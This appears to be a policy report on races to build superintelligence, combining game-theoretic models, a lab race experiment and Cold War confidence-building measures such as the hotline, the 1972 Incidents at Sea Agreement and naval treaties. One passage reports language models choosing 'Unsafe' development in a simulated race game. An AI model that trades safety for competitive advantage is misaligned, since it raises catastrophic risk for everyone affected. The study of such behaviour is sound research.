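A race is a prisoner's dilemma if each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, also called a trust game, the best choice depends on what the other side does. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help, but goes after a hare if he doubts that the other will.

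Measures that only reassure can work in a stag hunt, where convincing evidence that a rival is holding back is enough to make a state hold back too. They don't work in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state gains most by racing while its rival pauses. To work there, a measure must also change the payoffs or help the parties punish cheating.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show that the race to superintelligence could be either game. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause for safety. If a racing state wins, the chance of disaster is 15 per cent, so s = 0.85. If a pausing state wins, there is no risk (s = 1). A state gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − W for losing safely and −C in a disaster, where W is the winner's advantage and C is the harm from losing control of the AI. Unlike in the earlier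 models, a disaster can be much worse than a rival's victory.

The chance of winning is again logistic. Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), does the opposite job to decisiveness, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to m = 10. The following payoffs come from inserting W = 1 and σ = 0.1 into the preprint's formulas, for two equally capable states:

| A state's choice and its rival's | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 3 |
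|---|---|---|
| Pauses while the rival pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races while the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Races while the rival races | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| Pauses while the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 |

If C = 1, a state does better to race whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If C = 3, it does better to pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races, so the game is a stag hunt.

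### Four outcomes of a superintelligence race

Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for each state. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ be the boost that racing gives. A state will pause if its rival pauses when

C ≥ W(1 − exp(−B))Q/(1 − s) − 1

and it will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ sW(exp(B) − 1)Q/(1 − s) − 1

For equal states with the settings used in the table, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, in what they call Trust, the states may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does.

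The remaining outcome, Subversion, occurs only when one state is more capable than the other. If the lead is 0.2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The risk of disaster is then about 6 per cent, against 15 per cent if both race, because the laggard still usually loses. But the laggard is harder to persuade than an equal rival, and at C = 2 it would reject a mutual pause that two equal rivals would accept.

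A smaller prize (W) or more uncertainty (σ) makes a pause easier. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the threshold for Trust from 1.6 to about 0.8, and doubling σ to 0.2 has almost the same effect.

A threshold of 1.6 is fairly low. A government would favour a mutual pause if it thought losing control of AI was twice as bad as winning safely was good. But it would also have to accept that the risk from racing is 15 per cent. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Those answers concern AI in general, not the extra danger of racing. If the risk from racing is 5 per cent, the threshold for Trust rises to about 2.9.

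Two other assumptions in this model favour restraint. First, a "pause" still ends with one state building superintelligence, but without any risk, so the model assumes that extra time would solve the safety problem. Second, a racing state can't lower its safety below 0.85, whereas equal and fully hostile rivals with the same decisiveness would lower it to 0.2 in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

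Roussel and colleagues argue in a preprint that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite public letters and polls since 2023 and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but a government gives up far less by setting up an institute to test models than it would by pausing AI development. They also accept that competition still dominates relations between states.

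### Why a worse disaster may fail to deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Tan models two players deciding when to deploy AGI. V is the value of AGI that works as intended, π is the chance that it does, D is the cost of a disaster to each player, and I is the cost of the investment. If the winner takes everything, the player that deploys first expects

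πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other player expects

−(1 − π)D

The disaster harms both players equally, so its term is the same in both lines and cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. The condition for deploying is therefore πV > I, however large D is.

Suppose that π = 0.5, I = 1 and D = 10. A player will deploy first once V exceeds 2, but it expects to gain from deployment only once V exceeds 12. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Each player deploys there at an expected loss because it would be worse off if its rival deployed instead. If D rises to 100, a player will still deploy first once V exceeds 2 but expects to gain only once V exceeds 102, so a larger disaster widens the region without delaying deployment.

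Both models include a disaster that everyone shares, and the result depends on whether waiting can prevent it. Tan assumes that if a player waits, its rival deploys at the same moment instead, with the same chance of failure, so waiting does not reduce the risk. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the risk disappears if both states pause, so a high enough C makes them willing to pause.

Tan attributes the difference to timing. A model that allows cooperation describes states before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way, in which each player expects the other to accelerate. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike survives as long as its rival also refrains, so a larger disaster does make attacking less attractive.

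Which assumption fits AI depends partly on whether rivals can see each other waiting. Tan argues that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival was far from AGI, the leader could take time over safety. Near the end of the race, the same monitoring could lead a laggard to deploy an unsafe system because it saw it was about to lose. Tan doesn't derive this argument from his equations, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also conclude that openness is safer early in a race than late.

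If a player thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, the disaster term no longer cancels, and a larger D gives that player more reason to go first. The same equation implies that the player loses this motive if it comes to believe its rival is equally careful. Evidence about testing and precautions could therefore reduce the pressure to race in a way that evidence about capabilities might not, though players would still want to win the prize.

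Tan also considers sharing the prize. If the second player received half the value of AGI, neither would gain by going first. In the example with D = 10, a share of about 45 per cent would delay deployment until it benefited the two players together. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, since the winner of a race for a dominant technology might refuse to share.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

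A leader can reward a laggard for holding back during the race instead of promising a reward after it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Similarly, under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and received help with peaceful nuclear technology.

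The bargain enforces itself because the laggard can resume its programme if the leader stops sharing. This gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word, and neither side needs perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can work where a leader could not credibly promise to pay the laggard instead.

When the reward for leading is high, the bargain works only if the laggard is neither too far behind nor too close. This is plausibly because a distant laggard poses too little threat for the leader to offer it a deal, while a close one has too good a chance of winning to accept. The bargain is therefore hard to apply to AI, where a few months of progress could turn a distant laggard into a close one. Shared discoveries might also help the laggard catch up in the technology it had promised not to pursue, since AI research for different purposes uses many of the same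 methods.

### Racing in the laboratory

In all of these models, states calculate their interests and act on them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

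Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in every round. It earned 2.4 points against a rival who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe, while choosing Safe earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. The player furthest ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

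These rules make a small lead very valuable. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one switches to Unsafe once, that player wins outright. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the switch creates only a 10 per cent risk of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings to about 99 points. But if both players choose Unsafe throughout, they can expect only about 7 points each.

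The data supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern in an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest statistical models, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round by about 1.8 to 1.9.

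The finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has less support. Among players who had just played Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to play Unsafe, but this effect was barely statistically significant when the analysis included first-round choices and not significant when it excluded them. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

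Participants were also more likely to return to Safe after a rival had played Safe. This result is more useful for confidence-building, because visible restraint may encourage a rival to hold back too. But every player could see the other's moves. Without a comparison group that raced in secret, the experiment can't show whether openness itself helped. The setback also fell only on the winner who had taken the risk, whereas in the formal models a disaster harms everyone.

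Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the human participants had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for its Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 per cent for three of Google's Gemini models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 per cent, but did not play the way people did. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns and found that people produced all eleven, while most of the models kept to a few.

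A language model may choose a move in the game without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a separate, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models they compared with people, so some of those may have understood the game better.

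They also ran races with three to five players. When the instructions did not describe the company's executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 per cent of its decisions when leading and 33 per cent when last, as the falling-behind account predicts. When the instructions described an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent).

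## Did rules of conduct and crisis channels survive past arms races?

While the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build missiles and warships, they also agreed to set up a direct line between their leaders for emergencies and to follow rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea. These agreements did not limit missiles or warships. Later agreements let European states watch each other's military exercises. The arms race did little damage to these measures, while political ruptures and wars did far more. However, a new weapon did destroy at least one much older rule of conduct.

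### The hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. That December, the United States proposed a direct link between the two leaders, and on 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum creating this hotline. Arms control talks had otherwise reached a stalemate, and Miller (2020) describes the hotline as the first exception.

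The link carried printed text instead of speech. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), its planners feared that spoken words might be mistranslated and that a passing tone of impatience might sound like a threat. A written message also gave each side time to think. Operators tested the link 24 times a day, but leaders used it sparingly.

The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline almost two dozen times during the Six-Day War of June 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. Washington used it to explain American fleet movements in the Mediterranean, which the Soviet Union could have mistaken for preparations to join the war. President Nixon also used the hotline during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan and the 1973 war between Israel and Arab states.

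The historian Bernd Greiner doubts that the original hotline mattered much. He says in DW's *Ukraine war* that the two sides tested it but never used it for an acute decision. The messages of 1967 count against this. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) makes a more limited criticism. Moscow gave the hotline no special diplomatic significance, so it used it for much more than the founders had intended. The article also concludes that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, and that it loses much of its value if ordinary diplomats can't work at the same speed.

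The US-Soviet hotline outlasted several breakdowns in relations. eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* recounts that President Carter used it in 1979 to denounce the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, in what he later called the sharpest message of his presidency. President Reagan proposed an upgrade in May 1983, and *Agreement to Expand US-USSR Comm Link* (1984) records the July 1984 deal. Between those dates, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles.

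The hotline agreement stayed in force, and both sides complied, which required little more than keeping the line staffed. The hotline let each government explain itself, but nobody can show that a war would have started without it.

### Incidents at Sea

The naval arms race caused the confrontations that the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement addressed. In the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into a worldwide one, and its ships met American ships far more often. Crews bumped each other's ships, flew low over decks and staged mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes at the aircraft carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes the crash as part of nearly a decade of dangerous encounters.

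The agreement covered conduct in some detail. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists lists its main rules:

- Ships must avoid collisions and keep out of each other's formations, and a ship watching the other fleet must do so from a safe distance.
- Crews must not stage mock attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or shine lights on its bridge.
- Pilots must approach with caution and must not perform aerobatics over ships.
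- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft.

Ships signalled their intentions with international codes and, as Ross (2015) notes, extra flag signals for the two navies. Complaints went through the naval attachés in each capital, and the navies met every year to review what had happened. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

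The reviews kept this work separate from the arms race. Before the first review, in 1973, Vice Admiral Weinel told the American delegation to take no interest in Soviet secrets. "I don't give a damn if they were building seventeen aircraft carriers," he said, according to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016). Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off hardly arises in such a meeting, because neither navy has to open a base to inspectors to discuss a near-collision that both saw.

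Incidents between the American and Soviet navies became rarer, though the figures are rough. Pedrozo, repeating another author's estimate, says they fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. But Bogart, reviewing Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, reports that it lists only a little over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including encounters with the Chinese navy. At 40 a year, the Americans and Soviets alone would have passed that total in eight years, so the two counts must be based on different definitions of an incident. Relations also improved in general in the early 1970s, which may account for some of the fall.

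The navies' behaviour in crises is better evidence. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and no serious incident occurred between them. Pedrozo partly credits the agreement, although he opposes a similar one with China.

A harder test came after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The following April, the United States complained of six violations in eight days around USS Harlan County, a landing ship observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that the Soviets could then claim that the United States had breached the agreement, and that the review was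 the place to seek redress for violations. His argument prevailed, and the delegation went to Moscow as planned, but declined the more extravagant entertainment.

Both navies changed their behaviour because of such meetings. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, American officers would raise it at the next review and it would stop. The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

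In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, and Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested through the channel provided by the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out". He said the Soviets stopped, and another American admiral found them very conciliatory at the 1984 review. This testimony comes mostly from American officers, who had reason to speak well of a process they ran. But it is plausible because the Soviet navy also had a reason to protect the agreement. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought that dealing directly with the US Navy raised the Soviet navy's standing above that of the other Soviet services.

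The American and Soviet fleets met more often in these years because American strategy had changed. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, finds that conduct remained correct and professional, with small exceptions, and that the navies' own channel was more effective than ordinary diplomacy at changing behaviour.

The agreement had important gaps, however. According to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, it had no rules for encounters between submarines because the United States insisted on leaving them out. It also applied only on the high seas. In February 1988, two American warships sailed close to the Crimean coast to assert a right of passage through waters the Soviet Union claimed, and Soviet warships rammed both. A book review published by Air University attributes the confusion in this encounter partly to the high-seas limit, because the rules were unclear in disputed waters.

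Within those limits, the agreement held in all three senses. It stayed in force through a naval arms race, both sides mostly complied, and it probably prevented accidents. Its record became more mixed after the Cold War. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reported that the two countries reaffirmed it in Naples in June 2016, after several aggressive passes by Russian aircraft and ships. They met again in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

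The United States and Russia stopped their high-level military dialogue shortly before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine but kept an emergency link open. In February 2026, on the day their last nuclear arms treaty ended, they agreed to restart the dialogue, according to The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*. The emergency link, the simplest channel, therefore outlasted both the regular talks and the limits on weapons.

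Starting a new agreement is harder in such a climate. Twelve NATO members have incidents-at-sea agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding War in Europe*. In October 2026 Denmark declined Russia's offer of a similar agreement, according to the Russian state outlet RT's *Дания отказалась от соглашения с Россией о предотвращении ЧП в море* (2026).

### Notice and inspection in Europe

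On land, both blocs feared that an exercise could conceal preparations for an attack. From 1975 European states, together with the United States and Canada, agreed to announce large exercises in advance. They later tightened the rules for land forces:

| | Exercises that require notice | Notice | Observers | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helsinki Final Act, 1975** | More than 25,000 troops | 21 days | By voluntary invitation | None |
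| **Stockholm Document, 1986** | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | Required from 17,000 troops | Up to three a year in each state, with no right of refusal |
| **Vienna Document, 2011 edition** | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | Required from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Up to three a year, plus visits to check declared forces |

The Helsinki Final Act's rules were easy to evade. In September 1981, during the crisis over Poland's Solidarity trade union, the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise near the Polish border without saying how many troops would take part. The Reagan administration later accused it of violating the Act.

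The Stockholm talks opened in January 1984, two months after the Soviet walkout from the missile talks, and produced a much stronger agreement. In August 1987, with the arms race still under way, American officers inspected an exercise near Minsk, on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union accepted this inspection after Mikhail Gorbachev became its leader in 1985, which fits Vaynman's argument that upheaval in a rival country can make intrusive monitoring worth trying.

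The first Vienna Document followed in 1990. It also created an emergency procedure that lets a state ask a neighbour to explain unusual military activity and gives the neighbour 48 hours to reply.

These measures began to break down long before 2022. The Hudson Institute's *Shattered Hopes* describes how Russia and the West were accusing each other of violating existing agreements even before Russia first intervened in Ukraine in 2014. The rules also left room for evasion. A state does not have to give 42 days' notice of an exercise if its own troops get no advance warning, and Russia held many such exercises. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers. NATO officials thought the real number was much higher.

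In February 2022, with Russian forces massed on its border, Ukraine used the Vienna Document's emergency procedure to demand an explanation. Its foreign minister said Russia did not answer, and the invasion began less than two weeks later. FPRI's *The Art of the Possible* (2022) concludes that the document made it possible to call out the build-up but not to reverse it or prevent the attack.

The Vienna Document was arguably never meant to prevent the attack, because CBMs exist to stop wars that neither side intends, and Russia intended this one. Russia's refusal to explain itself was also a warning. But the document can't reassure states now, because they know that a government planning an attack will evade or ignore it. It is still formally in force, but between Russia and the West it is largely no longer observed or useful. States were supposed to update it at least every five years, but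 the 2011 edition is still the latest. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) describes an update covering AI as unlikely any time soon. *From crisis to strategy* (Graef, 2025) argues that the organisation behind the document, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, could still help monitor a future ceasefire and rethink the rules for exercises.

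The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory at short notice and share the photographs. The United States left in November 2020, and Russia followed in December 2021. The United States had complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. It also accused Russia of using the flights to choose targets for precision weapons, the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. The treaty still applies among its other members, but the two main rivals can no longer use it to observe each other from the air. The targeting complaint suggests that an arms race contributed to the treaty's decline, though distrust and disputes over compliance contributed more.

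### The India–China border

India and China never agreed where their Himalayan border runs, so their soldiers patrol overlapping areas along a Line of Actual Control. Their 1996 agreement banned them from opening fire within two kilometres of the line. It also called for limits on troops and heavy weapons near the line, but the two governments never settled the numbers, partly because they could not agree where the line runs.

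In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley with stones and clubs. Twenty Indians died, and China later acknowledged four deaths on its side. Horowitz and Scharre think the restraint on firearms probably saved lives, but it was not complete. That September each side accused the other of firing warning shots, the first gunfire on the border in 45 years.

The agreements stayed in force, and soldiers largely followed the rule on firearms. But the agreements failed to keep the peace along the line because of a territorial dispute, which both countries had worsened by building roads and posts nearby. The firearms rule worked better than the proposed limits on troop numbers because a soldier who reached for a gun would have invited gunfire in return, while a government that withdrew troops risked losing territory.

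### US–China military channels

The United States and China set up regular talks on maritime safety in 1998. The talks did not prevent a Chinese fighter from colliding with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan Island in April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. The two sides then used the talks to discuss the collision, including at a special meeting in Guam that September. In 2014, they added rules for encounters between ships and aircraft.

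China has also cut these channels to express displeasure. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled the maritime talks and two other military dialogues. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. His successor, who was under American sanctions, refused a formal meeting with Austin in June.

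Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, and the maritime talks resumed in April 2024. The most recent session took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. The two militaries reviewed how they had applied the encounter rules over the past year, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026).

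The agreements survived, but the channels failed when relations were worst. The immediate cause was a political rupture over Taiwan and the Chinese balloon. The failure's effect on safety is harder to judge. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. That count begins almost a year before China suspended the talks, so the suspension can't explain all of the intercepts.

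In 1980 the Navy's chief considered postponing that year's review, but the Pentagon went ahead, partly because the meeting was the place to complain about Soviet conduct. China made the opposite choice in 2022. It complains less about how American ships and aircraft behave than about their presence, and Pedrozo argues that a copy of the 1972 agreement would suit this dispute poorly. Washington and Moscow both wanted freedom to sail and fly near foreign coasts, whereas Beijing regards American surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, as a threat. For China, a channel that makes these missions safer may also make them easier to continue.

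Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, also objected that an agreement would treat China's navy as an equal. That argument is weaker now, because China has three aircraft carriers. In his 2012 comparison, it had none and the United States had eleven. His point about harassment by civilian ships is still useful, because an agreement between navies does not bind them. In 2009, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels stopped in front of the American surveillance ship Impeccable and forced it to make an emergency stop.

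### Do these measures last only because they ask so little?

None of these measures made a rival give up a missile or a warship. A sceptic could say the measures survived arms races because they did not interfere with them. The 1972 agreement supports this view, since the United States kept submarines out of it.

Prize law, an older set of rules, broke down when submarines made it dangerous to follow. European states had developed it over several centuries to regulate attacks on ships in wartime, including what a captain owed to the crew of a ship he captured. Surface ships could tolerate these rules, but a submarine in the First World War could follow them only by surfacing, which exposed it to attack. States had tried to adapt the law, but Horowitz and Scharre note that the incentive to break it was too strong, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's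 model, the gain from cheating had become too large.

CBMs exist to prevent accidents, so they can succeed without limiting arsenals. Preventing accidents can still require real restraint. The Soviet and American navies gave up forms of harassment they had practised for years, and the Soviet Union admitted foreign inspectors to its exercises. But such measures don't slow a race, and both fleets kept growing more capable under the 1972 agreement.

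Low military demands also can't fully explain why some measures lasted. Answering Austin's call would have required almost no military sacrifice from China, and Russia could have answered Ukraine's question without moving any tanks. Both refused because refusing was worth more to them politically, or because an honest answer would have revealed a plan. The measures that lasted required little militarily, but they also dealt with events that both sides wanted to avoid and gave officials on each side a reason to keep meeting.

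### Encounters between AI systems

Several provisions of the 1972 agreement would suit encounters between drones, uncrewed ships and other autonomous systems. Its rules on distance and mock attacks cover behaviour that a rival can see. Advance notice would also help. Miotto gives the example of a state that sends an AI-guided surveillance drone to its border. Its neighbours may care more about why the drone is there than about how well its software works, and the state can explain this without revealing the code. He expects states to refuse more intrusive measures, such as publishing a military system's limitations.

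Annual reviews by the people who operate the systems might be even more useful than they were in the 1970s, because a programmer could correct a whole fleet of drones with one update, where a navy had to teach a new procedure to hundreds of captains. But an update could also introduce a new fault across the fleet, so a year between reviews may be too long.

The 1972 agreement depended on human qualities that are harder to reproduce in autonomous systems. Ross notes that it relied on the self-control of ship commanders. Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that a human officer can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but that no AI system could understand such broad guidance. Current language models can interpret such an order, but this doesn't show that they would apply it reliably in a confrontation. The rules for autonomous systems would therefore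 have to be more explicit than those of 1972, and designers would have to build them in before deployment.

A hotline would do less to stop an exchange that lasts seconds. Some autonomous systems are meant to keep working after they lose contact with their operators, so two leaders could agree to stop a clash and still be unable to recall the machines. A preset rule, such as holding fire unless attacked, would have to work without a call. The hotline would still be useful afterwards, when each government needed to know whether the other had ordered its machine's actions.

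An agreement would also need to cover more than navies and the high seas. The 1988 ramming happened in disputed waters, and the ships that stopped the Impeccable were civilian. Coastguards, contractors and companies can operate drones, and a state could send them where the rules did not apply.

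## Did limits on weapons survive past arms races?

Limits on weapons constrain rivals more than hotlines or rules for ships at sea do, but several of them lasted a long time. The naval treaties between the world wars held down the number of battleships for almost 15 years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, and a ban on medium-range missiles lasted 31. The parties kept competing, mostly in weapons that the agreements did not cover. No treaty has limited the nuclear forces of the United States and Russia since the last one expired on 5 February 2026.

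### The naval treaties, 1922–1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense. In Washington in 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to scrap many of their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a fleet, and to build almost no new ones for ten years. The treaty also limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

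Japan's smaller share disadvantaged it less than the ratio suggests, because the treaty also stopped the United States and Britain from fortifying most of their bases in the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Hong Kong. A battle fleet needs docks and fuel near the fighting, so an American fleet that crossed the ocean would have been weaker than its tonnage implied. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a 2018 paper, describes these limits on ships and bases as an attempt to make defence easier than attack. But it also describes the ratio as something that Washington and London imposed on Japan for their own advantage.

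The treaty had no inspectors, but a capital ship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report it long before it was ready to fight. Britain's Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. It accepted that a rival might exceed the tonnage limit slightly in secret, but a small excess would hardly matter. The treaty was a closed deal in Coe and Vaynman's sense.

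The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. France could call up trained conscripts in an emergency, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspection could have dealt with both problems, since Allied officers had already supervised Germany's disarmament closely, and even the French conceded that the supervision worked. But the victors would not accept inspection themselves. Coe and Vaynman recount that the United States feared inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

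The competition at sea moved to cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships. The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have, and the main navies soon began building cruisers of exactly that size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a cap. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States had few overseas bases and wanted larger ships with a longer range. In London in 1930, eight years after the Washington treaty, the three main powers agreed on 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, with further caps on light cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

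The London treaty caused a political crisis in Japan. The naval staff had demanded 70 per cent of American tonnage in heavy cruisers, and the treaty allowed about 60. Officers accused the government of overruling the navy on a matter of national defence, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the next year. The Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, and civilian politicians lost much of their control over policy. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty. It walked out of a new conference in January 1936 after the other powers refused it equality, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year.

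Japan had also cheated by declaring several of its cruisers lighter than they were, and Germany later understated the size of its battleships. The Admiralty had expected to miss small tonnage violations like these, and they did not end the treaties. Coe and Vaynman attribute the end of the system to political change in Japan and Germany. After the treaty lapsed, Japan began building two battleships of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, and hid them so well that American intelligence underestimated their guns for most of the war. The Admiralty had been right that a rival could not hide the number of its ships, but it had overestimated how much it could learn about each one.

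These naval treaties stayed in force, and the great powers largely complied with them. For more than a decade, those powers spent less on large warships than they otherwise would have, at a time when they agreed on no other important limits. Many people regard the treaties as a failure because war came anyway, but whether they failed depends on whether their purpose was to save money or to prevent war.

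### SALT I: counting launchers and missing warheads

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on strategic nuclear forces, but the talks produced no agreement. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a similar agreement in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made this possible. By then each side could photograph the other's missile silos from space and count them, so neither had to admit inspectors.

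This required a less demanding standard of verification. In the first decade of the nuclear age, the United States had insisted that inspections be proven effective before it would accept any limit. Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* describes how strategists around Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin replaced this demand with a test of adequacy. Monitoring was good enough if it could deter serious violations or reveal them in time for the other side to respond. A few hidden missiles would make little difference to a superpower that had more than a thousand.

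One of the two SALT I agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, banned nationwide defences against missiles and allowed each side two small sites with 100 interceptors each. A later protocol cut this to one site. President Johnson had explained the reason for limiting defences in a secret letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967, quoted in Perkovich's *No Losers*. Johnson wrote that Congress was pressing him both to build defences and to add missiles that could penetrate Soviet ones. He warned that Moscow would then feel bound to do the same, and that both sides would pay "colossal costs" without becoming safer.

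The second agreement froze the number of launchers, the silos and submarine tubes from which each side could fire long-range missiles. It allowed the United States 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600, with separate ceilings for submarines. But it did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. The United States had begun to deploy missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in 1970. Each of these missiles could release three or more warheads aimed at different places, and its silo looked much like any other from above.

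After the agreement capped missile launchers, both sides added bombs and warheads, which were harder to limit because satellites could not count them as they could launchers. Pentagon figures from the period put the American strategic force at about 5,700 bombs and warheads in mid-1972 and about 9,200 at the start of 1979, although the United States had 1,710 missile launchers in both years. The Soviet total doubled over the same period, from about 2,500 to about 5,000.

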